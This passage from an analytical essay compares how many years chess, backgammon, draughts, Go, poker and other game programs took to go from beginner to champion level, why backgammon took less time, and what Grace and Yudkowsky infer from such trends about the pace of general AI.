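| Chess, to a match win | 1957, rating of about 800 (judged) | 1997, Deep Blue (measured) | 40 |
| Chess, to a higher rating | 1957 (judged) | 2006, Rybka (measured) | 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 (judged) | 2017, AlphaGo (measured, plus Grace's argument) | over 30 |
| Draughts, early start | About 1956, Samuel's demonstration (judged) | 1994, Chinook (measured) | about 38 |
| Draughts, later start | Before 1961, the win against Nealey (judged) | 1994, Chinook (measured) | over 33 |
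| Backgammon, to parity | 1974, work on BKG begins (no level known) | 1993, TD-Gammon 2.1 (judged) | 19 |
| Backgammon, from intermediate | 1977, BKG (judged) | 1993, TD-Gammon 2.1 (judged) | 16 |
| Backgammon, to superhuman play | 1974 (no level known) | 1998, TD-Gammon (measured by rollouts) | 24 |
| Backgammon, latest end | 1974 (no level known) | 2002, claim in print (judged) | 28 |
| Limit hold'em, to beating professionals | 1997, Loki (judged) | 2008, Polaris (measured, after correction for luck) | 11 |
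| Limit hold'em, to a near-perfect strategy | 1997, Loki (judged) | 2015, Cepheus (measured) | 18 |
| Heads-up no-limit hold'em | 1984, ORAC (judged) | 2017, Libratus (measured) | 33 |
| Any form of poker | 1970, Waterman (measured, but over only 50 hands) | 2019, Pluribus (measured) | 49 |

Unlike most of the end dates, almost none of the start dates are measured. Programmers arranged matches with champions because a win would make news, but they had little reason to document a program that could barely beat a novice. More careful research would therefore probably change the start dates more than the end dates. If it found earlier programs at the same level, the crossing times would be longer.

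### Backgammon was faster than chess

The longest interval for backgammon in the table is 28 years, and the shortest for chess is 40. The gap is wider when both games are measured by the same standard. Backgammon took 19 years to reach parity and chess took 40, while superhuman play took 24 years in backgammon and 49 in chess. Grace's ratio of two decades to four fits both comparisons well.

The chess figures start with a beginner, so a comparison from intermediate level requires an estimate of when chess programs reached that level. AI Impacts gives 1500 as the rating of an average chess player. A straight line between the two ends of Moravec's graph reaches 1500 around 1971, and Coles's trend line reaches it around 1964. Chess programs therefore took 26 to 33 years to get from that rating to Deep Blue, while backgammon programs took 16 years to get from BKG's intermediate play to TD-Gammon's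 parity. An average chess player and an intermediate backgammon player may not be equally skilled, but the gap between the two intervals is large.

An unknown early program could lengthen the backgammon interval. To match even the shorter chess interval, that program would have had to play like a beginner by 1962 if the interval ends in 2002, or by 1953 if it ends with parity in 1993. Berliner seems to have had no notable predecessor even in the early 1970s.

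A program's first match win against the reigning champion is a poor marker for the end of the crossing in backgammon, because dice affect the result. The forty-year figure for chess uses this marker. Applied to backgammon, it gives only five years, from 1974 to BKG's victory over Luigi Villa in 1979, which would make the gap far larger. Berliner himself thought Villa was the better player. The marker is less misleading in chess, which has no dice, though Deep Blue's six games were not decisive either.

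Backgammon also took less time than Go and draughts, which each took more than 30 years even by their lowest figures. The difference is small if backgammon's end date is 2002, but programs reached parity much sooner in backgammon, after 19 years compared with about 38 in draughts.

### Poker's place depends on the variant

Poker can come first or last in the table, depending on the start and end points chosen. Limit hold'em programs took 11 years to go from above-average play to beating leading professionals, less than any interval for backgammon. The interval from Waterman's program to Pluribus is as long as the strict figure for chess. Even within heads-up hold'em, the intervals range from 11 to 33 years.

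Some of this spread comes from the programs' different starting levels, and ORAC's is uncertain. The 33 years for no-limit poker cover only the top part of the human range if ORAC was an expert, but most of the range if it was weak. They therefore don't show that poker programs were slower than backgammon programs over the same span of skill.

Grace published her post on 21 January 2015, less than three weeks after the Alberta group announced its near-solution of heads-up limit hold'em. The best people still won at no-limit, as they did against Claudico that spring. If her remark about poker meant that programs had already passed the best players, it could therefore apply only to limit hold'em, where the 11 or 18 years since Loki are much closer to the two decades of backgammon than to the four of chess.

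No single form of poker had taken four decades by the time Grace wrote. Counting from Waterman's tests in 1968 to Polaris in 2008 gives that figure, but the two programs played different forms of poker.

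## Why backgammon took about half as long as chess

Chess programs took 40 years to reach parity with the best human player, from the start of work in 1957 to 1997. Backgammon programs took 19 years, from 1974 to 1993. The 21-year difference comes from backgammon programs starting 17 years later and reaching parity four years sooner.

Most of the gap therefore comes from backgammon's later start. This is also true for superhuman play, where the later start accounts for 17 of the 25 years. If both games are timed from intermediate level, it accounts for 6 of 10 years or 13 of 17, depending on when chess programs reached that level.

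### The later start

Backgammon's later start explains its shorter time only if the date of parity depended more on the computers and general methods available than on how long people had worked on the game. Draughts, whose programs reached parity in 1994, gives this idea some support. Programmers took up chess, backgammon and draughts as much as 18 years apart, but programs for all three reached parity within four years of each other.

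Computers were certainly better by 1974. Bernstein's chess program ran on an IBM 704, which executed about 40,000 instructions a second. The program considered only seven plausible moves at each turn and still needed about eight minutes to choose one. BKG ran on a PDP-10, and even the earliest model was roughly ten times as fast as the 704.

By the end of the two intervals, the advantage had reversed:

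| | Chess | Backgammon |
|---|---|---|
| Computer at the start | IBM 704 | PDP-10 |
| Instructions per second | about 40,000 | about 400,000 or more |
| Computer at parity | Deep Blue, with custom chess chips | A workstation |
| Positions examined per move at parity | about 36 billion | a few thousand |

The Deep Blue figure assumes three minutes per move at 200 million positions a second. The TD-Gammon 2.1 figure assumes that a handful of plays passed the program's first selection and that each needed about 400 evaluations.

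Faster computers did little for backgammon at first. BKG already moved almost instantly, and the best program of 1989 was probably no stronger than it had been ten years earlier. Speed mattered once programs learned by self-play, because training takes far more arithmetic than playing. Tesauro's best network without expert knowledge played 200,000 games of about 55 moves each. It scored about 20 plays per move, and each score used about 8,000 weights. That comes to

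200,000 × 55 × 20 × 8,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹² multiplications,

leaving out the work of adjusting the weights. Spread over two weeks, it is about 1.5 million a second.

The IBM 704 could do at most about 12,000 floating-point additions a second, so 1.8 × 10¹² operations would have taken it nearly five years. A large computer of 1963, which could do 250,000 additions a second, would have needed about 80 days. TD-Gammon 2.1 played 7.5 times as many games, which alone would have increased the time on the 1963 computer to more than a year and a half.

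A well-funded group could therefore have trained a network as strong as Neurogammon in the 1960s, if anyone had known how. But backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight in a multilayer network affects the error, became widely known only in 1986, and Sutton published TD(λ) in 1988. Tesauro's first self-taught networks followed within about four years.

The later start is therefore a good explanation, though it helped more by making better methods available than by making better machines available. Neither backpropagation nor TD(λ) came out of work on backgammon, so a backgammon project begun in 1957 would probably have had to wait for them too and would have reached parity in 1993, after 36 years, close to the 40 years that chess took.

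An earlier start might have led someone to find such methods sooner, which is the weak point in this argument. Samuel's draughts program was learning partly from self-play in the 1950s. But *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998) reports that most researchers later gave up on that approach because it worked badly on larger problems and self-taught players tended to develop eccentric, brittle strategies.

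### Less research effort

Backgammon took less time than chess even though less research went into it. Berliner put the total work on BKG at almost four person-years, and Tesauro was the sole author of the main papers on TD-Gammon. Deep Blue's team worked for eight years at IBM, or twelve counting their work before they joined. The team had several full-time staff, designed its own chips and consulted a grandmaster. Even three people working for eight years would be 24 person-years, and Deep Blue was only one of many chess projects.

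Chess programmers also had better feedback. They had held annual tournaments between programs since 1970, and Berliner thought organised competition was the main reason chess programs improved so much in the 1970s. Backgammon programmers had nothing comparable until the Computer Olympiad of 1989.

If the extra effort put into chess brought the date for chess forward at all, the gap would have been wider than 21 years had both games received equal effort, and the other explanations have to account for that wider gap.

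### Too many positions to search

Backgammon should also have been harder for a computer because of its branching factor, the average number of positions that can follow from a single move, or ply. Its figure of about 400 compares with the 30 to 40 that Tesauro gives for chess and the 8 to 10 for draughts. The difference grows with every ply:

| Plies | Backgammon, 400 per ply | Chess, 35 per ply |
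|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 35 |
| 2 | 160,000 | 1,225 |
| 3 | 64 million | about 43,000 |
| 4 | 25.6 billion | about 1.5 million |

At Deep Blue's speed, a program that examined every position could look about four plies ahead in backgammon and nearly seven in chess. Chess programs can look much further ahead with a shortcut called alpha-beta search, which skips the remaining replies to a move once one reply refutes it. In the best case this doubles the depth, to nearly fourteen plies. The shortcut is much weaker in backgammon because of the dice. A strong reply with a roll of 3-1 does not refute a play, because that roll comes up only two times in 36 and the program must average over all possible rolls.

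Every faster computer could make chess programs stronger, and programmers had a reason to keep their evaluation functions simple. Berliner pointed out that a chess program evaluated hundreds of thousands of positions per move, so each extra instruction slowed the search. BKG could spend longer evaluating each play because it had so few to consider.

The large branching factor therefore led backgammon researchers to improve evaluation, the part of a program that learning can improve. Chess researchers had less reason to do this while deeper search kept producing results. Kit Woolsey noticed the difference in how the programs played. He thought chess computers were tremendous when they could calculate and weak in vague positions, while TD-Gammon was "just the opposite".

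Programmers wrote and tuned evaluation functions for fifteen years without producing an expert-level program, so the push towards evaluation was not enough. Self-play also had to work, and the dice seem to have helped it do so.

### Tesauro's reasons why self-play worked

Tesauro gave four reasons why backgammon suited a program that taught itself.

The dice take the program into a variety of positions, including ones it would not have chosen. In a game without chance, a program playing itself may repeat a narrow set of games. It can then settle on a terrible strategy that looks sound because the copy it plays against never exploits its flaws. Researchers had seen this happen in draughts and Go.

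Backgammon games eventually end even when both players move at random, because checkers go backward only when hit. In some other games, random players might move their pieces back and forth forever, and the program would never get a result to learn from.

The value of a backgammon position tends to change gradually. Moving one checker a little further might change the true chance of winning from 60% to 58%. With perfect play, a chess position has only three possible values (win, draw or loss), so moving the king to a neighbouring square in an ending can turn a certain win into a draw. Tesauro presumed that these jumps would be harder for a network to learn.

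**Useful simple rules.** The network first learned a simple weighted sum, which already beat typical beginners and gave it a good base for learning subtler ideas. Tesauro guessed that a similar sum in chess might play much worse than a beginner, because the value of a piece on a square depends so much on the other pieces.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Tesauro saw the network learn simple ideas first, and others had documented the failures in draughts and Go. Researchers who tried similar methods in Go and Othello found it important to add randomness to the training games. But Tesauro worked out the reasons after his program had succeeded, and he had no version of backgammon without dice for comparison. He presented his remarks on chess as guesses.

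### A much simpler learner

Pollack and Blair tested how much of TD-Gammon's success came from backgammon itself rather than the learning method. They took a network like Tesauro's, with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, and replaced temporal-difference learning with hill-climbing, about the simplest method available. The program made small random changes to all the weights of the current champion network, then had the altered network play against the champion. If the altered network won clearly enough, the program moved the champion's weights towards those of the altered network.

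Luck was the main obstacle. A challenger no better than the champion would win at least three of four independent games 31% of the time. Pollack and Blair therefore had the two networks play each pair of games with the same dice and the sides reversed, so that identical networks would always split the pair. They also moved the champion's weights only 5% of the way toward a winning challenger's, so that a weak challenger that won by luck would change the champion only slightly. As the champion improved, they raised the requirement from three wins in four to five in six, and then to seven in eight.

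The starting network, with every weight at zero, won almost no games against Pubeval, a moderately good public program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. After 20,000 rounds the champion won about a third of its games, and after 100,000 it won 40%. The best network won about 45%.

The method was sensitive to its settings. When Pollack and Blair repeated the run ten times with the same schedule, only one network became competitive. When the program instead raised the requirement only after challengers had been winning more than 15% of the time, all ten networks became competitive.

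They concluded that temporal-difference learning "was not essential" to TD-Gammon's success and that backgammon itself had helped a great deal. They agreed with Tesauro about the dice but thought randomness alone was not enough. Monopoly also has dice, but an early lead tends to grow, while in backgammon the lead can change hands until late in the game.

To measure this, they took 100 positions from each stage of games their best network had played against itself, and played each one out 200 times. While the two sides could still hit each other, the chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85%, so almost every move still mattered and the program could learn from its consequences. In many other games, an early blunder leaves the loser with nothing to learn from the rest of the game.

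Another of their experiments supports self-play more directly. They trained new networks against fixed opponents, using their champions from rounds 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Networks that played the weakest champion learned quickly and then levelled off, while those that played the strongest learned very slowly at first. A network that played the current champion did better than all of them because its opponent stayed close to its own level.

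### Tesauro's reply

Pollack and Blair believed their best networks were about as good as Tesauro's 1992 networks. Tesauro (1998) disputed this in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”* by testing his old networks against the same benchmark over 10,000 games each.

| Network | Games won against Pubeval |
|---|---|
| Hill-climbing, 20 hidden units | 40%, best about 45% |
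| Temporal-difference learning, 10 hidden units | 50.7% |
| Temporal-difference learning, 20 hidden units | 55.7% |
| Temporal-difference learning, 40 hidden units | 60.2% |

Tesauro estimated the gap between the two methods, for networks of the same size, at 400 to 550 rating points. The FIBS formula for one-point matches gives nearly the same range, 373 to 551. Tesauro put an average human at about 1500 on that scale and a world-class player at 1900 or more, so the gap between the methods was about as large as the gap between those players.

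Tesauro also suggested why hill-climbing had stalled. Pubeval uses only weighted sums of the raw board, one for races and one for everything else, so a network that uses its hidden layer should be able to beat it. When he repeated the experiment, he reached 41% at best and found that the weights were still very small when progress stopped. A hidden unit with such small weights responds almost in proportion to its inputs, so the layer adds almost nothing to a plain sum.

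Tesauro is right about the strength of the networks, and Pollack and Blair acknowledged in their final version that his comparison had cleared up the matter. But part of their conclusion still holds, because a crude method taught a network to play backgammon passably from nothing, which suggests that the game makes the early stages of learning easy. The program needed temporal-difference learning to get from there to strong play, and it also needed expert features and search to reach the top.

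Nobody ran the same hill-climbing program on chess, so the experiment lacks an important control for comparing the two games. It supports the view that dice and reversals help learning, but it does not measure how much time they saved. They cannot have saved any before the late 1980s, because until then programmers were still writing the rules by hand.

### A narrower human range

Backgammon programs may also have had a smaller gap to close between a beginner's skill and the best player's. The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014) describes Bill Robertie's way of measuring this gap. The measure uses a chain of players, from the best in the world down to a complete beginner, in which each player beats the next 75% of the time. The number of steps in the chain is the number of skill classes in the game.

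In chess, each class spans about 200 rating points, so a range from 0 to 2800 contains 14 classes. Robertie estimated 8 for backgammon, 8 for no-limit hold'em, 8 for draughts and 40 for Go. He called the backgammon number an intelligent guess and said he had real experience only of chess, backgammon and no-limit hold'em. Chris Bray (1995) printed an earlier version of Robertie's table, with 10 classes for poker, in his backgammon column in the *Independent*.

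The ratio of 8 to 14 is 0.57, and the ratio of the crossing times is 19 to 40, or 0.48. That looks like a good fit, but it depends on an arbitrary choice. Robertie compared one game of tournament chess with a 25-point backgammon match because both take four or five hours. At that length the FIBS formula matches the chess formula, so his 8 classes cover about 1,600 FIBS points. In a longer match the better player wins more often, and each class covers fewer points. The number of classes therefore rises with the square root of the match length:

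- In a 7-point match, backgammon has 8 × √(7/25) = 4.2 classes.
- In a 77-point match, it has 8 × √(77/25) = 14, as many as chess.

A larger dataset has the same problem. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020) computed Elo ratings from large records of real games and measured the spread of the ratings. They included players with at least 25 matches.

| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Wins for a player one standard deviation better | Matches needed |
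|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 279 | 83.3% | 1 |
| Chess | 172 | 72.9% | 3 |
| Backgammon | 24.8 | 53.6% | 89 |
| Two-player no-limit hold'em | 22.9 | 53.3% | 105 |

The last column gives the number of matches the better player must play to have a 75% chance of winning more than half of them. By this measure, the spread of skill in chess is seven times as wide as in backgammon. But an online backgammon match is much shorter than a tournament chess game and depends more on luck. If each match was one game, the FIBS formula gives a backgammon spread of about 124 points over a 25-point match, five times as wide as over one game. That is 72% of the chess figure, so most of the sevenfold difference reflects luck in short matches.

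The players also differ. The chess records come from tournaments and the backgammon records from a website where people play for money. The poker records come from tournaments with a $3.50 entry fee, which few leading professionals are likely to have entered. *Measuring Skill and Chance in Games* (Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler, 2017) acknowledges that the result depends on who is playing. If every chess player in the data were equally good, its method would classify chess as a game of pure chance.

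The range of skill from beginner to champion is probably somewhat narrower in backgammon than in chess, but the width of that range does not predict how long programs take to cross it. If crossing times depended mainly on the number of skill classes, programs would take about the same time per class in every game. Chess took 2.9 years per class and backgammon 2.4, but draughts took nearly 5, with the same number of classes as backgammon. Go has five times as many classes as backgammon, and programs took at most 49 years to cross them, or 1.2 years per class.

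### A weaker human standard

The best backgammon players may have been easier to catch because people understood the game less well than chess. In 1980 Berliner wrote that backgammon theory was still at an early stage, while chess, draughts and Go had large bodies of undisputed theory. Leading players often disagreed about the right move, and textbook answers were quite often wrong. Rollouts later overturned expert opinion even on opening moves, which players face in every game.

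Berliner's experience also suggests that the standard was not hard to approach. He was little more than a beginner when he started BKG, but by 1980 he considered himself an advanced intermediate, slightly better than the program. However, as a former chess champion with a strong program to practise against, he was hardly typical.

Backgammon probably had fewer professional players than chess in the 1970s and 1980s, though good counts for the two games are lacking. A smaller pool of serious players tends to produce a weaker best player.

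The rollouts of TD-Gammon's matches allow a rough estimate of how much difference a stronger standard would have made. Suppose that the best people had made half as many errors as Robertie and Davis, losing about 0.09 points per game through their moves. If the program's own losses fell steadily from 0.163 in 1993 to 0.050 in 1998, it would have reached that level in about

5 × (0.163 − 0.09) / (0.163 − 0.050) = 3.2 years,

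or in 1996. The crossing time would have been 22 years instead of 19. To delay the program beyond 1998, people would have had to play more than three times as accurately as Robertie and Davis did. Doubling is missing from this estimate, but a weaker standard seems to be worth a few years and not two decades.

Chess champions were also far from perfect play, though backgammon experts may have had more to learn than chess experts in 1990. By 2008 the best program on the SSDF list was rated nearly 400 points above Kasparov's record rating.

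Draughts fits this explanation better than the one based on the number of skill classes. Its theory was well developed, Tinsley almost never lost, and its programs took about twice as long as backgammon programs to reach the best human players. However, draughts programs, like chess programs, started in the 1950s, so backgammon's later start also explains the difference.

### Chess by self-play in 2017

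In 1995 Tesauro wrote that self-play in games without dice would need an outside source of randomness. Researchers were already trying his method on chess, but the programs that passed the best human players relied on search and evaluation functions designed by people. No self-taught program beat the strongest of these programs until 2017.

That program was AlphaZero, from the company DeepMind, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). It started with random weights and only the rules. For each position, its network estimated the final result and gave each move a probability. During training, the program used the network to guide a search before every move. It then adjusted the weights to bring the estimates closer to the actual result of the game and to shift the probabilities towards the moves the search had ranked highest.

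AlphaZero passed Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours of training. After nine hours and 44 million games, it played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. A score of 64% corresponds to a lead of

400 × log₁₀(0.64 / 0.36) = 100 points.

AlphaZero evaluated about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so better judgement of each position accounted for much of AlphaZero's strength.

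This shows that self-play does not require dice. But DeepMind had to build in some of what backgammon provides naturally. AlphaZero added random noise to its choice of moves, which gave it varied positions, and it declared a game drawn if it went on too long. Sudden changes in value were also less of a problem than they might seem, because AlphaZero learned the average result between imperfect players, which changes more gradually than the result of perfect play.

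The remaining difference was one of cost. AlphaZero's training used 5,000 specialised chips to play the games, each capable of up to 92 trillion simple operations a second. Running them for nine hours at a tenth of that speed gives

5,000 × 9 × 3,600 × 9.2 × 10¹² ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ operations,

nearly a billion times the 1.8 × 10¹² of Tesauro's early network. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the games, because AlphaZero became far better than any human at chess while that network was only a strong intermediate at backgammon. Allowing for the difference in strength would still leave an enormous ratio. Learning chess in this way was out of reach on the computers of 1992.

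Comparing programs that learned by self-play therefore roughly separates the effect of the game from that of the method. Such programs reached champion level in backgammon in 1993 and in chess by 2017, up to 24 years later. Much of that delay came from chess itself, which gives a learning program less help and requires more computing. Some of it may reflect a lack of interest, since few people needed a self-taught chess program once search programs had beaten the best human players. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, notes that methods designed for chess had worked well, while no one had managed to write good rules of thumb for Go.

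Backgammon programs matched the best human players in 1993 through learning, and chess programs did so in 1997 through search. Which method worked first depended on the game, and each method depended on the technology of its time. The two dates are only four years apart, so chess took longer mostly because its programmers had started 17 years earlier.

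## Whether board and card games share one pattern of progress, and what has been inferred from it

When Grace remarked that backgammon and poker programs had "progressed similarly" to chess programs, she may have meant that programs take decades to cross the human range in any game, that they improve steadily on the way, or that they go through the same sequence of methods. A game can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

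### Whether the crossing takes decades

In chess, Go, draughts, backgammon and poker, the interval ranges from 11 years for limit hold'em, measured from above-average play, to 49 years for chess under the strict test. Othello, Scrabble and bridge are further cases, though their early records are sparse.

Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over any of their opponent's discs that they trap. In 1982 Paul Rosenbloom described Iago, the first major Othello program, which lost both its games against world-class players. In 1997 Michael Buro's program Logistello won all six games of a match against the world champion, Takeshi Murakami. A program that was only Murakami's equal would win all six games once in 64 matches. Iago was probably well above beginner level already, so progress from beginner level to beating the world champion must have taken longer than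 the 15 years between the two programs' results.

The first documented Scrabble program dates from 1977. Brian Sheppard's program Maven came second in a strong human tournament in 1986, and in 1998 it won 15 of its 23 games against leading players. An evenly matched program would do at least that well about one time in ten, so the score alone is weak evidence that Maven was better. But an analysis of one of the 1998 matches found that Maven lost 9 points a game through mistakes, while its opponent, Adam Logan, lost 40. Scrabble programs therefore took about 21 years from the first attempt to reach the level of the best human players.

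Programmers began working on bridge in the early 1960s, but the commercial programs of the 1980s were still very weak. In 1998 the program GIB lost narrowly to two world champions over 14 deals, and it came twelfth among 35 leading players in a contest of card play. It was worse at bidding, the other half of the game. After 35 years, bridge programs were good but had not caught up with the best human players.

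So programs took more than ten years to cross the human range in each of these games, and usually two decades or more. Grace acknowledged that machines took only years in some other tasks, such as arithmetic and easy board games. The quiz show *Jeopardy!* is a doubtful case. AI Impacts found that programs needed two or three years to get from the level of the lower champions to beyond the best one. Its figure of a decade for the full range is based only on a guess that this range was at least four times as wide.

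### Steady progress in chess

If chess programs' ratings had risen in a straight line from 800 in 1957 to 2800 in 1997, they would have gained 50 points a year, reaching 2100 in 1983 and 2350 in 1988. Programs actually passed 2200 and 2400 at about those dates, so the later half of the record is close to a straight line. The earlier half depends on the doubtful rating of Bernstein's program.

Faster computers explain much of this. Chess programs gain 30 to 60 rating points each time their computing power doubles, according to Grace. If computing power doubles at regular intervals, ratings rise in a straight line over time.

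A rough calculation shows how much of the rise this could account for. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, estimated that an ordinary computer would need about 40,000 instructions to do the work a chip did on one position. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer executing 8 × 10¹² instructions a second. The IBM 704 executed about 40,000, so the ratio is 200 million, or

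log₂(200,000,000) = 27.6 doublings.

At 30 to 60 points each, these doublings account for 830 to 1,660 of the 2,000 points that chess programs gained. The rest must have come from better programming. The calculation assumes that a doubling added as many points in 1960 as in 1990, which nobody has established.

### Bursts of progress in other games

Backgammon programmers could not rely on faster computers in the same way. Searching one ply deeper multiplies the work by about 400, so computing power must double 8.6 times to keep up. At one doubling every 17 months, the average rate between the IBM 704 and Deep Blue, each extra ply would take 12 years. In chess, alpha-beta search at its best needs only 2.6 doublings per ply, or less than four years.

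Nearly all of the improvement in backgammon programs between 1979 and 1993 came in the last four years, after Tesauro changed the method. The best program of 1989 was probably no better than BKG in 1979, which would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points per game to world-class players. By 1993 TD-Gammon had cut the loss to a few hundredths of a point. The 1979 and 1993 results alone would suggest a steady gain of about 0.025 points per game each year.

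Draughts programs also improved in bursts. In the late 1970s a program from Duke University beat Samuel's, and its developers thought it might be among the ten best players in the world. Tinsley disagreed, and they gave up after failing to arrange a match with him. Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began work on Chinook in 1989. In 1992 Chinook lost to Tinsley by only four wins to two in a 40-game match, and two years later it matched him. Few people were therefore working on a strong program for most of the 38 years in the draughts record.

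Go seems to show the sharpest jump. The blogger Scott Alexander recalled in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) that the program Handtalk won a prize in 1997 for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. By September 2015, still no program had beaten a professional on equal terms. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one.

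Some of this jump was only apparent. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog, argues that AlphaGo improved gradually inside DeepMind but that its progress looked sudden to outsiders because the company kept the intermediate versions private. The professional ranks in Go also seem to be closer together in strength than the amateur ones, so a program that passes through them all has improved by less than the titles suggest. Even so, DeepMind's progress was fast compared with the decades before it.

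The change in heads-up no-limit hold'em was similarly abrupt. Claudico lost to professionals by 92 mbb/h in the spring of 2015, and Libratus beat a similar team by 147 in January 2017. The difference is 239 mbb/h in less than two years. Taking standard errors of 50 and 40, its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(50² + 40²) = 125,

so there was a real improvement, of uncertain size. Libratus beat the best program of 2016 by only 63 mbb/h. One likely reason for the difference is that people could exploit Claudico's errors in reading bets, while rival programs did not look for such errors. A jump measured against people can therefore be larger than the same jump measured against machines.

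### How sparse measurement distorts the curves

Missing results can hide a jump, as in backgammon, or create the appearance of one, as in Go. Wrong early estimates can also make a jump appear at the wrong date. In the late 1980s, Bill's developers called their Othello program one of the best players in the world, if not the best. Buro later found that Bill was only about as strong as a version of Logistello that looked three plies ahead, which was mediocre by the human standards of 1997. Either people had improved a great deal in a decade or Bill had never been as good as its developers thought. A graph based on their estimate would show programs passing the best human players several years too early.

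Whether progress looks steady also depends on the measure. The commenter on Astral Codex Ten complains that someone can always find, after the event, a measure that makes progress look like a straight line. In limit hold'em, for example, the average loss of the Alberta group's programs to Cepheus fell steadily from 2007 to 2011, but their exploitability rose by two-thirds in 2009. A claim that progress was steady is therefore informative only if the person making it chose the measure beforehand, or if the measure is the one that players use, such as a rating.

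By that standard, chess is a good example of steady progress, and limit hold'em after 2007 is a fair one. Backgammon, draughts and no-limit hold'em advanced in bursts. Six-player hold'em cannot be classified because Pluribus is its only well-tested program.

### Whether the methods followed one sequence

| Game | Earlier methods | First program to match or pass the best people | Its main method |
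|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Learning, partly by self-play | Chinook | Deep search, with tables of endings |
| Chess | Selective search | Deep Blue | Deep search on special chips |
| Othello | Search with hand-made evaluation | Logistello | Deep search, with evaluation fitted to 11 million positions |
| Backgammon | Written rules, then imitation of experts | TD-Gammon | Self-play, with shallow search |
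| Scrabble | Fast listing of legal plays | Maven | Simulating the next few turns |
| Go | Written patterns and small local searches | AlphaGo | Neural networks, self-play and search |
| Limit hold'em | Rules, opponent models, linear programming | Polaris | CFR on a smaller model of the game |
| No-limit hold'em | CFR on smaller models | Libratus | CFR, with further solving during play |

Programs for these games did not progress through the same methods in the same order. Draughts programs learned from experience in the 1950s, but Chinook later passed nearly every human player by searching deeply. Chess programs passed people by search and only later learned by self-play, while backgammon programs learned first and added deeper search later. Poker needed equilibrium methods, which have no counterpart in the history of computer chess.

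The programs share some weaker similarities. Most combined some form of lookahead with a way of judging the resulting positions. Those for games with chance or hidden information also tended to use random simulation. Maven played out about 1,000 short continuations before choosing a word, and GIB dealt the unseen cards about 50 different ways before playing one. Backgammon programs used rollouts, and Loki simulated the betting.

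These similarities are too general to predict much. In 2001 leading researchers expected that Go programs would need many more decades to beat the best human players, because Go has too many possible moves at each turn for the search methods that had worked in chess. Programs did it 16 years later, using a method that had already worked in backgammon.

### How independent the games are

The eight games are not independent tests. Othello programs reached the level of the best human players in 1997 and Scrabble programs in 1998, close to the dates for backgammon, draughts and chess. All five dates fall within five years, which suggests a common cause, most obviously the speed of computers in the 1990s. Another possible cause is that organisers arranged suitable matches in those years. The annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence hosted contests in Scrabble,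 backgammon and bridge in 1998 alone. Researchers had suspected for a few years before the 1997 Murakami match that Othello programs were superhuman.

Some of the same people and institutions also worked on several of the games. Berliner wrote leading programs for both backgammon and chess, and Schaeffer worked on both Chinook and Poki. IBM employees developed Bernstein's chess program, Samuel's draughts program, TD-Gammon and Deep Blue. Methods also moved between games. Temporal-difference learning developed from Samuel's work on draughts, and AlphaGo's designers in turn relied on self-play.

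If programs for several games pass the best human players at about the same time, how long each took mostly reflects when people started working on it, as it does for chess and backgammon. Programs that passed the best players in the 1990s could not have taken much more than four decades, because computers had not existed for longer.

The choice of games biases the comparison. In a comment on Alexander's Slate Star Codex post, "alexsloat" argues that people compare humans with computers only where both have a realistic chance of winning, and not, for example, at compiling spreadsheets. Discussions of crossing times rarely include games that machines mastered quickly, such as Connect Four, which researchers solved in 1988, and this omission makes the crossing look slower than it usually is. Leaving out games in which people are still ahead makes it look faster, because those crossings are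 already long and still unfinished.

AI Impacts has the same problem in its list of crossing times, where every entry but one is a game.

### Grace's inference to general AI

Grace argued from the games that if programs cross the human range slowly in narrow tasks, general AI should also take some time to get from barely employable to capable of AI research. A general system would combine many skills that cross the human range at different times, so its overall performance should not change much faster than the separate skills do. She also saw no clear reason why a more general method should improve faster than narrow ones.

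The argument about combined skills works if overall performance is an average, but less well if a job fails whenever one part of it fails. A system that does each step of a ten-step task correctly 90% of the time completes the whole task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If its success rate at each step rises to 99%, it completes the task about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). A modest improvement in each skill can therefore make an unreliable system reliable.

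Grace herself cautioned that chess, Go, backgammon and poker are similar enough that all four could be exceptions. She also suggested that hardware may have driven most of the progress in games, while better algorithms or more data might drive progress in general AI. The difference matters because programs for backgammon and no-limit hold'em improved quickly once they had the right method. Her suggestion about hardware fits chess better than Go, where tournament organisers in the 1990s limited programs to a single ordinary processor. AI Impacts adds that an AI able to improve itself might cross the range much faster.

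Grace's most speculative caveat concerns how well human thinking scales. Brain size has a correlation of about 1/3 with intelligence, and its standard deviation is about 10% of the average. Doubling a brain is therefore a change of about seven standard deviations in size on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to about two in intelligence. If intelligence has half that effect on chess, measured in standard deviations of about 300 rating points, doubling the brain is worth

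2 × 0.5 × 300 = 300 points,

compared with the 30 to 60 that a chess program gains from doubling its computing power. An AI that worked as people do might then cross the range five to ten times as fast for the same growth in hardware.

Grace called each of these correlations problematic. The estimate also extrapolates from ordinary brains to one twice the normal size, and it rests on the assumption that size caused the whole difference. It shows that faster scaling is possible, but not that it is likely.

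### Yudkowsky's narrow human range

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, took the opposing view in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He argued that the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny in the space of possible brain designs. Their brains have the same parts, arranged in the same way, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either. People see a wide gap between the two men because they deal only with other people. On this view, an AI that reached the village idiot's level would soon pass Einstein.

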